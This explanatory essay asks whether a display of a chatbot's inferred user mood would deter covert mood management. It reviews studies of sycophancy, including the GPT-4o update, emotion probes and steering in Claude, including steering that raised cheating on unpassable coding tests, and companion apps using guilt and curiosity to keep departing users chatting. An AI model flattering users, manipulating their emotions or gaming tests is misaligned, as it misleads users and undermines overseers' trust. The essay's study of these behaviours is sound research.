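# Would showing users a chatbot's reading of their mood curb covert mood management?

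## What would be shown, and what is it meant to stop?

A mood display is a proposed part of a chatbot's interface that would show users what the chatbot infers about their feelings. It is meant to address a worry about chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can pick up signs of a user's emotional state and adjust their replies without telling the user. Much of that adjustment is harmless or kind, but some may shade into flattery or into using people's moods to steer them. Supporters of the display hope that people can more easily resist, correct and punish an influence they can see.

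Here, an emotional inference is a chatbot's estimate of what a user feels or emotionally wants. The chatbot may put the estimate into words ("you sound worn out"), or the estimate may exist only in the numbers computed while producing a reply. It is part of the user model, which is everything the chatbot internally represents about the user, such as their probable age, expertise and temper. Verbs such as "infer" and "assume" refer to computation and don't imply that the chatbot has a mind.

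The following example is used throughout. A user tells a chatbot that a friend's criticism of their business plan stung, then pastes in the plan and asks for an opinion. The chatbot praises the plan, while a mood display beside the conversation reads "discouraged, seeking reassurance".

### Sycophancy

If the plan is weak, the praise is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Sycophancy can take forms less familiar than flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. So a sycophantic reply can match a user's anger instead of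 cheering them up.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that praise and agreement can also occur separately. A model agrees when it adopts the user's position, and it praises when it rates the position, the work or the person highly. A chatbot could call the business plan brilliant and still advise against launching it this year.

Sycophancy is harder to distinguish from ordinary warmth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting a reply as sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a view of themselves; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift weakens the reply's "epistemic integrity", meaning its grounding in evidence and its readiness to correct. "That must have hurt" passes as empathy because it doesn't make the reply less accurate, but leaving out a flaw in the revenue forecast does not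 pass. The rule has so far been tested only in a pilot in which annotators labelled 48 items.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how often the company's chatbot, Claude, was sycophantic when users sought personal guidance. About 6% of a large sample of conversations sought such guidance. An automated grader, which checked, among other things, whether Claude's praise was in proportion to the merit of users' ideas, found sycophancy in 9% of those conversations and in 25% of the ones about relationships. Anthropic's explanation for the higher rate is that users argue back more often in conversations about relationships, and Claude gives way more often when they do. The figures don't show that an inference about mood caused the sycophancy, even though conversations about relationships are emotional.

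### Covert mood management, and how it differs from tact

The display is meant to stop a narrower problem, covert mood management, which means using an undisclosed inference about a user's emotions to change or maintain their mood for an end they have not chosen. This overlaps with sycophancy, but either can occur without the other. A chatbot that flatters everyone alike is sycophantic but doesn't need to read anyone's mood. A companion app that detected loneliness and made the user feel guilty about logging off would be managing their mood without flattering them.

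The definition draws on a philosophical account of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Rational persuasion differs because it openly offers reasons for the other person to weigh. One of the paper's examples is a 2017 Australian newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described an ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "a failure". Facebook maintained that it never used this information to target advertisements.

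Considerate people often read someone's mood and act on it, which is part of tact. To distinguish tact from covert mood management, one can ask whether the chatbot discloses its reading of the user's mood, whether its reply is intended to influence that mood, and whose goals the reply serves.

Disclosure is the easiest to check. A chatbot that writes "you sound discouraged, so I'll start with what works" has stated its inference, and the user can reply that they would rather hear the bad news first. But silence alone is weak evidence that something is wrong, because a good editor who sees that a writer is upset will soften the opening of a critique without mentioning it.

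It is harder to establish whether a reply aims to influence the user's mood. Psychologists call the human version extrinsic emotion regulation, which *Emotionally Intelligent People Use More High-Engagement and Less Low-Engagement Processes* defines as acting with the goal of influencing another person's emotions, upwards or downwards. Nobody can look up a chatbot's goal, but a workable substitute is to hold the business plan fixed and vary the user's apparent mood. If discouraged users hear that the plan is strong and cheerful users hear that the same plan has a flaw, the chatbot's verdict depends on the user's mood.

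Whether mood management is objectionable depends mostly on whose goal the reply serves. The psychological literature distinguishes regulating a feeling for relief from regulating it as a means to something else, such as better performance, a distinction set out in *Helping to Feel Better or Do Better?* Either can be innocent. Someone who asks a chatbot to cheer them up has chosen relief, and someone who wants to repair a plan may work better once calm. Mood management becomes a problem when it serves another party's goal, such as a longer session, a thumbs-up or a renewed subscription. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which offers a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, separates the judgement of whether an influence is manipulative from the later judgement of whether it benefits the user or arises from competing incentives. The answer can be unclear, since a nudge that is good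 for society may still be paternalistic towards the person nudged.

In the running example, the user asked how good the plan is. Praise that lifts the user's mood but hides the plan's flaw doesn't help them find out.

The working definition follows Susser and colleagues, except that it doesn't require intention. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode shows why. Nobody set out to make the model flatter users. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. They also note that it can emerge from training without any malicious instruction.

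Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, and some count open guilt-tripping as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) locates the wrong in deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, which an influence could do openly. Once the mood display is on, the chatbot's inference is disclosed, so covert mood management ends by definition, even if the chatbot keeps praising weak plans as before. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden only if the person could not easily become aware of it, so a display that nobody reads might make the influence count as open without protecting anyone. A fair test of the display therefore has to measure whether replies become more honest or users become harder to sway.

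### How a display could read a mood

A mood display could measure a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model converts each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, then transforms that list through many layers. The activations carry whatever the model has extracted from the conversation so far, possibly including signs that the user is discouraged.

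The standard tool for getting at such information is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes activations as its input. In its basic form it is a single formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h)

Here h is the list of activations at one chosen layer, often several thousand numbers long, and w is a list of weights of the same length, which the researcher obtains by training. The dot means multiplying each activation by its matching weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts that sum to a number between 0 and 1. This number, p, is the probe's estimate of the probability that the user is discouraged.

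In a toy case with three activations, suppose h is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and w is (1.0, 0.5, 1.0). The products are 0.5, −0.5 and 2.0, which add up to 2.0. The sigmoid of 2.0 is about 0.88, so the display might show "discouraged, 88%". A sum of zero would give 50%, meaning that the probe's output doesn't favor either answer.

To find the weights w, a researcher collects conversations labeled by whether the user was discouraged, runs them through the language model and records its activations. A training procedure then adjusts w, without changing the language model, until p is high for conversations with discouraged users and low for the others.

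A working probe shows only that the model's activations contain the information, not that the model uses it when composing a reply. Researchers test for that by steering, which means adding or subtracting the direction w in the activations and checking whether the reply changes.

A cruder way to get a reading is to ask the model for one. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, prompted models to state their top guesses about the person writing. Given a message from someone who had not been invited to a friend's wedding, a Llama model's first guess was "Hurt and Seeking Validation", with a probability of 0.5. That is close to the label in the running example. But a stated assumption is more text from the same model, and it could differ from whatever shapes the reply. Cheng and colleagues also trained probes on such statements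 and used the probes to steer the model, which ties the statements more closely to the model's computation.

### Where the proposal came from

*Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) traces the broader idea of a chatbot dashboard to an exchange in which the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what to wear to a formal work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her in the masculine. When she suggested a dress, it switched to the feminine. She and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg wondered what else the system was inferring about its users.

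In the essay *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (May 2023) argued that chatbots need instruments, as cars need fuel gauges and ovens need thermometers. Their closest comparison was a Tesla's touchscreen, which shows the driver the car's model of the road around it. Cars on the screen sometimes flicker and jump between lanes. Viégas and Wattenberg thought this useful because it reminds the driver that the model is fallible.

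The essay's argument rests on a conjecture that neural networks contain interpretable models of the things they deal with, even when no engineer put them there. Two such models seemed important for almost any chatbot: its model of the user (the User Model) and its model of itself (the System Model). The essay gave sycophancy as one reason to show the User Model. Its other example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had told a user "You have not been a good user". Users can notice open hostility, but the essay called sycophancy less obvious and "thus more pernicious". It suggested that if researchers could find an internal feature for a negative judgement of the user, the interface should flag it the way a car flags low fuel.

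Viégas and Wattenberg also saw that some readings might be unwelcome. A coding assistant may accurately estimate a programmer's skill, but some people would find that number reassuring and others would find it insulting. They proposed applying an old rule about speech by asking whether each reading is true, necessary and kind. A reading such as "Discouraged, seeking reassurance" could easily be true but unkind.

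The essay mentioned the user's mental state only as one possible part of the User Model, and suggested that many critical parts would be more mundane, such as age or nationality. It called its whole argument "tentative and untested" and was written without any user studies. The authors' laboratory later built TalkTuner, a prototype that displays demographic guesses, but no published experiment appears to have shown chatbot users the model's estimate of their feelings and then measured flattery or manipulation.

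Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) restated the dashboard proposal in *Dashboards for AI*, published in *The Bridge*, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering. The technical case looked firmer by then, because they could cite research in which people had found internal features and used them to control a model's output. They argued that showing users even a few such features might give them a worthwhile degree of transparency. They also made the political argument that speedometers make speed limits workable, and that a society that never sees what goes on inside its chatbots will struggle to agree on limits for them. That argument takes the dashboard beyond informing users and closer to being a tool of deterrence.

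### Feelings, wants and tactics

The label in the running example combines a claim about what the user feels ("discouraged") with the chatbot's assumption about what the user wants ("seeking reassurance"). The first can be right while the second is wrong, because someone hurt by a friend's criticism may badly want to know whether it was fair. Cheng and colleagues found a general mismatch of this kind: people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person to the same question, and the models don't account for the difference.

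Neither half of the label mentions that the chatbot is about to praise the plan. A display could show that instead. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes an interface for designers of companion chatbots that predicts a chatbot's behavioural traits from patterns in its activations, before anyone talks to it. Smith and colleagues' DISARM interface works on replies the chatbot has already written. It names the manipulative tactic, highlights the wording and points to the hidden incentive the tactic may serve. Both interfaces show the chatbot's conduct rather than an estimate of the user's mood, so results from such tools bear only indirectly on a label like "discouraged".

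Psychologists divide the human process in a similar way. *People with higher relationship satisfaction use more humor, valuing, and receptive listening* applies the Extended Process Model to couples. In this model, a person who regulates someone else's emotions first infers the feeling and forms a goal, then selects an approach, then carries it out using specific tactics. A reading of "discouraged" shows only the start of this process. The chatbot might then soften its criticism, postpone it or drop it, and the label would be the same.

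The user in the example would therefore have to work out for themselves that the label might explain the praise. A display that read "leaving out criticism because you seem discouraged" would state that link, but it would need much better evidence. A probe for discouragement cannot by itself show that the chatbot left out criticism for that reason.

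## Do chatbots read users' moods and act on them without saying so?

Research partly supports the claim that chatbots read users' moods and act on them without saying so. Language models detect users' feelings, and some make more mistakes when a user says they are sad. Inserting an estimate of the user's mood into a model can also change the tone of its replies. But each study below covers only one part of the process, and none followed a conversation from a real user's mood, through the model's estimate of it, to a flattering reply.

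### Reading emotions from activations

Even a small model holds a good deal of information about feelings. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion parameters, using a crowdsourced dataset that pairs short descriptions of events with emotions, such as a broken window with anger. On new descriptions, the best probe picked the right emotion out of ten 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that used only which words occurred in the text, with no access to the model's internals, reached 54.6%. The probe therefore recovered some information beyond vocabulary, but most of its accuracy didn't depend on that information.

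Bollepally and colleagues also recorded the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. While the model wrote its replies, emotional words in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention as the other words. The replies expressed less of the user's emotion than the messages did, with the largest drop for angry and furious users. Calming replies would produce this pattern, but so might the researchers' instruction to answer as a medical assistant in one or two sentences. The study is evidence only that the model infers users' moods, and Bollepally and colleagues note that attention doesn't reveal what caused a reply.

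To find causes, researchers have to change the activations as well as read them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did both at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a leading model. They first had Claude write 1,200 one-paragraph stories (twelve on each of 100 topics) for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", about a character who feels that emotion. They banned the word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations and dialogue.

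The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the fiftieth word or word fragment, when the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is then a difference between two averages:

v_e = m_e − m

Here m_e is the average for stories about emotion e, and m is the average across all the emotions. Subtracting m from m_e cancels out whatever the stories share, such as being short pieces of fiction. The researchers then found the main directions along which activations vary in a set of emotionally neutral conversations and removed those directions from every vector. Each resulting vector works like the weights w of a linear probe and gives a reading for its emotion at any point in a conversation.

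The readings depend on meaning as well as wording. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" reading rose in the model's later layers, even on the user's own words. The reading reflected the danger of the situation, so a display that presented it as the mood of this cheerful user would have been wrong.

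### The user as the "other speaker"

Researchers must separate a user's feelings from the emotional tone of the chatbot's own replies. To do this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, assigning each speaker an emotion at random. They then computed vectors for each speaker's emotion, separately for the person's turns and the assistant's turns.

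The vector for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn closely resembled the one for the person's anger during the person's turn. The researchers call these "present speaker" vectors. They also found "other speaker" vectors, which represent the emotion of whoever is not talking and were also much the same for both parties. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for a given emotion were nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so you can infer almost nothing from a high reading on one about the reading on the other.

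The same pattern appeared when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the assistant. So Sonnet 4.5 seems to have no direction reserved for the user's mood, or at least the researchers didn't find one. While the model writes a reply, the user is the other speaker. A mood display that took its reading then would need the other-speaker vectors, because the present-speaker vectors would reflect the tone of the reply.

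The researchers then steered Claude with the other-speaker vectors as it answered a bare greeting, "Hi, Claude." With the vector for a frightened other speaker, Claude assured the user that they were safe. The vector for anger produced an apology, and the one for nervousness produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help." This is the study's most direct evidence that an estimate of the user's mood can shape a reply, since the greeting expressed no emotion and only the inserted estimate changed. But the published samples are short, and several make little sense. With the vector for surprise, for example, Claude welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership. The experiment also doesn't show that Claude's use of the estimate is objectionable, since reassuring a frightened person is ordinary courtesy.

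Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest that the model may contain "emotional regulation" circuits, meaning groups of connected computations that govern the emotional flow of a conversation. They base this on which vectors lie close together. The other-speaker vector for anger lies near the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", as one might expect of a model that has learned to placate. The researchers also scored all 171 emotions for arousal, or intensity. The more aroused the other speaker's emotion, the calmer the present speaker's tended to be (a correlation of −0.47). Pleasantness showed no such relation (0.07), so the pattern doesn't amount to cheering people up.

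This is weak evidence for a circuit, which the study did not trace. The correlation describes the geometry of vectors derived from dialogues that Claude wrote, and the researchers acknowledge that Claude may have written better dialogues for pairs of emotions it would expect to occur together. Balancing of this kind could also simply be tact, and some pairings look like poor regulation, since the vector for a nervous other speaker is closest to "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated".

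### Warmth, sycophancy and harshness

The study's evidence on sycophancy comes from a different steering experiment, in which researchers gave Claude prompts where users make claims that are very unlikely to be true. They scored whether Claude pushed back and whether it was needlessly harsh. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the replies more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made the replies less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "angry", "desperate" or "afraid" also increased harshness, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

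One prompt came from a user who believed that their paintings foretold real events and was now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested that the matches were coincidence. It asked how many paintings had not come true and proposed sealing a dated one in front of a witness. When the researchers added the "loving" vector at a tenth of the typical activation size at that layer, Claude called the ability a "profound gift" and recommended painting joy and healing. When they subtracted the same amount, Claude raised much the same objections as it had without steering, but more bluntly. When they subtracted the "calm" vector, Claude swore and ordered the user, in capital letters, to see a psychiatrist.

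Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that developers should either aim for a balanced emotional profile or find ways to separate warmth from agreement. Sycophancy became more likely when the researchers pushed warmth beyond its normal level, but their data also suggest that Claude can be warm without agreeing. In another test, a user said they had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. The "loving" reading rose just before the reply, as it did for all eight prompts in that test, yet Claude said it was concerned and began to list problems.

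The researchers steered with the vectors from the stories, which resemble the present-speaker vectors. They therefore changed the emotional tone of Claude's side of the conversation, not its estimate of the user, which is what a mood display would show. In the business plan example, a display could correctly show "discouraged, seeking reassurance" while an excess of "loving" on the chatbot's side produced the praise. Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing the label itself by steering a model's assumptions about the user.

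Another experiment shows that an internal representation of emotion can change what a chatbot does without leaving a clear sign in what it writes, so a user might not notice such an influence unaided. The researchers gave Claude programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, and counted how often it cheated. As they raised the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In the example they published, the steered transcript contained no clearly visible sign of desperation, although when they subtracted "calm" instead, a capitalised outburst accompanied the cheating. The task did not involve a user's mood.

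### The search for a lasting mood

In the business-plan conversation, the user mentions the hurtful criticism and then pastes in several pages about revenue and marketing. If the hurt affects the verdict, the chatbot must still have information about it after processing those pages. The story-based vectors don't obviously carry that information, because they are local, meaning that they track whichever emotion matters for the next few words.

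Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a probe that would detect a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the speaker didn't express it. They generated dialogues whose introductions state how a character feels, and varied how the character then handled that feeling. They used a single classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt from the model's activations during that character's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

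| What the character did | Share the probe got right |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion naturally | 0.71 |
| Hid the emotion | 0.76 |
| Talked about a neutral topic | 0.39 |
| Wrote a story | 0.76 |
| Discussed other people | 0.83 |

The researchers treat the result as negative despite these good numbers. When they ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, the readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion. The probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues, such as phrases the writing model tends to use when a character is secretly sad.

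The mood may still be available to the model. A lasting state might exist in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the model may not need one, because attention lets it look back at the user's earlier words when they're relevant. Another of the study's tests supports the second possibility. A user says that their marriage has been either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" readings for the two versions remained different while the model processed the identical words, and they differed clearly just before the reply.

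So a feeling from the start of a message can affect the reply without a steady signal in between. What a mood display showed would depend on where in the conversation it took the reading. It might show nothing in the middle of the marketing plan but a lot just before the verdict.

### Sad users and warmer models

Researchers can also look for influence without examining a model's internals, by keeping a question fixed and changing only what the user says about their feelings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this with 2024 versions of GPT-4o and four open models. They first made a warmer copy of each model by training it to imitate rewritten chatbot replies. GPT-4o had rewritten these 3,667 replies, taken from real conversations, to show more empathy and validation, under instructions to preserve their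 meaning and accuracy.

The original and warm versions of each model answered questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On the plain questions, the warm versions were wrong 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, but anger and happiness did not change it significantly. Admiration or deference towards the model narrowed it to 5.24 points.

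The researchers also tested sycophancy directly by having the user say they believed a wrong answer. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the message also expressed an emotion. In the paper's illustration, a user who has been feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

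That warm reply mentions the user's sadness but omits that sadness makes a false answer more likely. A mood display that read "sad" would repeat what the chatbot had already acknowledged, and the user would still have no reason to doubt the answer.

Several checks support the view that warmth caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a curt, neutral style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so retraining itself did not cause the errors. The warm versions also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped. When the researchers instructed models to be warm without retraining them, accuracy fell by a smaller amount and less consistently.

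Of the behavioural studies here, this one comes closest to linking mood with a chatbot's verdict, but it is limited as evidence of mood management. The researchers didn't examine activations, so they can't tell whether an estimate of the user's sadness produced the errors or whether the models had learned to follow sad phrases with agreeable ones. They also didn't measure how anyone felt afterwards, so it is unknown whether the models improved users' moods by adapting their accuracy to them.

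It's also unclear how large the effect is in the chatbots people use. The 11.9-point gap is between a warm model and its original, so it doesn't measure how much sadness harms the accuracy of an unmodified chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that commercial systems may go through more sophisticated training, and that people may rarely confess sadness and ask a factual question in the same message. But companion apps invite more intimate conversations than the experiment did, and personal advice can seldom be checked against a known correct answer. Since the models date from 2024, the percentages can't be taken as error rates for the chatbots of late 2026.

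### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The clearest evidence that chatbots can influence people through emotion concerns companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when users say they are leaving. Across three datasets, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and they did so more often in longer ones.

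The researchers audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers assessed each reply to the goodbye and judged 59% emotionally manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average of the other five.

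The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer or hinted at something worth staying for. Some role-played physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm.

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 people to test whether such replies work, since an audit can't show that. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, then chose one of three goodbyes and sent it. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. All five lines kept people longer than the neutral farewell, after which people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages on average. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent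 3.6 messages. When it pleaded that it existed solely for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

In the statistical analysis, curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five lines. Neither enjoyment nor guilt accounted for the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even to a companion that had just pretended to hold them back.

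The experiment shows that a chatbot can influence users without reading their moods. A companion only has to recognise a goodbye to send one of these lines, which the researchers had scripted in advance. The audit used simulated users, who had no moods to read. A guilt trip is also hardly covert, although the commercial reason for it may be. A mood display might have shown the experiment's participants "relaxed, ready to log off", which would have been accurate but unhelpful. A label naming the tactic would have been more useful.

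De Freitas and colleagues attribute the replies to the design of the apps, because they appeared after only four exchanges and an app with a different purpose produced none. The contrast with that app is suggestive, but it is only one app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with randomly selected popular characters, and Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters. A character written as a jealous boyfriend may object to goodbyes even if the company didn't plan to keep people online that way.

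### Whether management requires intent

The term "mood management" implies intent, and the evidence so far contains no clear example of intentional management. OpenAI traces the GPT-4o episode partly to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The company had added user ratings as a reward signal, and these can favour agreeable replies.

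None of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy, and the problem got through them all. The results of the other tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that even trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. It also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

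These accounts don't report that GPT-4o adjusted its flattery to users' moods, and OpenAI's contains no evidence either way. Training on user ratings could make a model flatter everyone equally, but it could also teach the model to flatter selectively. Suppose that discouraged users reward praise with a thumbs-up more often than cheerful users do, and that cheerful users prefer useful criticism. Training would then push the model to praise only discouraged users, because that would earn the most approval. This would fit the definition of covert mood management even though no one had asked for it.

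Approval may contribute less to sycophancy than this explanation suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at successive stages of training in three small open models. Developers usually train a model first on vast amounts of text, then on example conversations to imitate, and finally on people's preferences between pairs of replies. By the end of the imitation stage, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

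These findings don't contradict OpenAI's explanation. Yang and colleagues studied models with three to eight billion parameters and used fixed sets of preference comparisons, whereas OpenAI added live ratings to the training of a much larger model. One of the three models also became more inclined to echo users' opinions after the imitation stage, going from 79.6% to 93.5%. But the results suggest that a chatbot can become sycophantic largely by copying accommodating replies. The warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues also suggests this, because it used only examples to imitate, with no ratings, and the copies still made their worst errors with sad users.

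Training can also reduce sycophancy. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with a version from before its final stages of training. Both answered a user who said they had stopped talking to most people because only the chatbot really listened. The early version said it was honoured by the user's trust, then expressed some concern. The finished version opened by saying it was concerned and that the isolation was a warning sign. The emotional readings also shifted away from "elated" and towards "gloomy". The researchers caution, though, that training a model not to display emotions may teach it to conceal them.

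Covert mood management has to serve some end that the user didn't choose, but no one has to intend that end. If intent were required, very little of this behaviour would qualify, and a company could escape the charge by not examining what its training signals reward. Training can supply the end without intent. If replies tailored to a user's mood survive training because they raise ratings or lengthen sessions, then the purpose of the tailoring is to raise ratings or lengthen sessions, even if no one planned it.

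A model that tells sad users comforting falsehoods because it imitates accommodating training examples is sycophantic in a way that depends on mood, but it's harder to name a purpose the falsehoods serve. The company may supply one later, when it chooses which version to release. OpenAI released the April 2025 update largely because trial users liked it, without having measured how much of the appeal was flattery. The flattering version therefore replaced the previous one largely because users approved of it, regardless of which stage of training had produced the flattery.

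## Why might exposure deter manipulation and flattery?

If a mood display had shown trial users of the flattering version of GPT-4o "discouraged, seeking reassurance" beside the praise for their work, some might have trusted the praise less and rated it lower.

Showing users the chatbot's reading of their mood could deter manipulation and flattery in three ways. Users could discount the flattery that follows. They could correct the reading or tell the chatbot to be blunt. The company could also change the chatbot because it expects journalists, regulators and courts to see what users see. These routes depend on different assumptions, so one could work even if another fails.

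### Discounting the praise

The theory behind discounting comes from research on advertising and sales. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. People learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them, and this persuasion knowledge shapes their opinion of both the product and the seller. A shopper who knows that the sales assistant earns commission will give less weight to "that jacket suits you". Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, say the model has grown in importance since 1994.

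Some invented numbers show how much a mood reading could matter to someone judging praise. Suppose that half of all business plans are good, and that a chatbot praises 90% of the good ones. It also praises a share r of the weak ones, and r depends on the user's apparent mood: 20% for cheerful users and 70% for discouraged users. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a praised plan is good:

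P(good | praise) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × r)

This comes to 82% for a cheerful user and 56% for a discouraged one. A discouraged user who assumes the chatbot treats everyone alike would trust the praise far too much, since it is barely more informative than a coin toss.

To allow for this, though, the user has to know that discouraged people get more undeserved praise, and the label doesn't include that. They would have to learn it from another source, such as news coverage, past experience or a label that names the tactic. Users could also discount praise too much. In the invented case, more than half of the praised plans are good even among discouraged users, so a user who dismissed all praise would abandon some good ideas.

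People also don't apply persuasion knowledge automatically. *Persuasion and attitude change* summarises work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people's suspicion of a persuader's motives depends on how easily those motives come to mind and how much mental capacity people have to spare. A display could bring the motives to mind by placing a reminder next to the reply. It can't do much about capacity, since someone asking about a business plan is mostly thinking about the plan. Shoppers also expect a sales assistant to sell, whereas someone who has asked a chatbot for advice may not be on guard at all.

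### How weak links compound

Discounting protects a user only if the display shows the right reading, the user notices it, and the user acts on it. The probability of all three is a product:

P(protected) = P(right) × P(notices, if right) × P(acts, if right and noticed)

With the invented values 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, the product is 0.063. Out of 1,000 replies in which the user's mood produced undeserved praise, the display would be correct for 700, and users would notice 210 of those readings and act on 63. This example shows that the display could offer very little protection even if the rate at each step seemed tolerable.

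A perfect probe would raise the result only from 6.3% to 9%, while getting every user to notice the reading would raise it to 21%. A company could therefore spend heavily on accuracy and help almost nobody if users don't look at the reading. But an intrusive display may teach users to dismiss it, as some warnings have.

Wrong readings can also do harm. The display would be wrong for 300 of the 1,000 replies, and at the same rates users would act on 27 of those readings. A discouraged user who was shown "cheerful" and acted on it would trust the flattery more.

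Supporters can reasonably reply that people use chatbots repeatedly. If a user had an independent 6.3% chance of catching each flattering reply, the chance of catching at least one of twenty would be 1 − 0.937²⁰, or about 73%. Someone who catches the chatbot once may be more sceptical from then on, with or without the display. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because some users would check the display often, while those who never checked it would still have caught nothing after twenty replies.

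Discounting could also affect training. If a company trains its chatbot on users' ratings, each user who marks down undeserved praise slightly reduces the reward for producing it. But if only 6% of users do this, everyone else's approval could easily outweigh their ratings.

### Correcting the reading

A user who sees a wrong reading could fix it before it does more damage. Viégas and Wattenberg gave the example of a 53-year-old Londoner who would want to know if a chatbot was giving them fashion advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland. Similarly, the chatbot in the running example rightly reads the user as discouraged, but the user wants an honest opinion. They could delete "seeking reassurance" or replace it with "wants to know what's wrong with the plan".

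Correcting the displayed mood helps only if the correction reaches whatever shapes the reply. The interface could turn the correction into a written instruction or steer the model's activations away from the old estimate. If the correction changed only the label on the screen, the user would believe they had solved the problem while the chatbot kept flattering them. An outside tester could check by correcting the label, asking the chatbot for its verdict again and seeing whether it changes when it should.

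Users can already type "don't spare my feelings", but they may not realise that the chatbot is being careful with them. The display prompts them at the moment when the request would be useful. If a user sees that the chatbot plans to go gently and decides to leave it that way, the mood management serves an end that they have chosen. A user who never looked at the display has made no such choice, and the company can't tell the two users apart if neither says anything.

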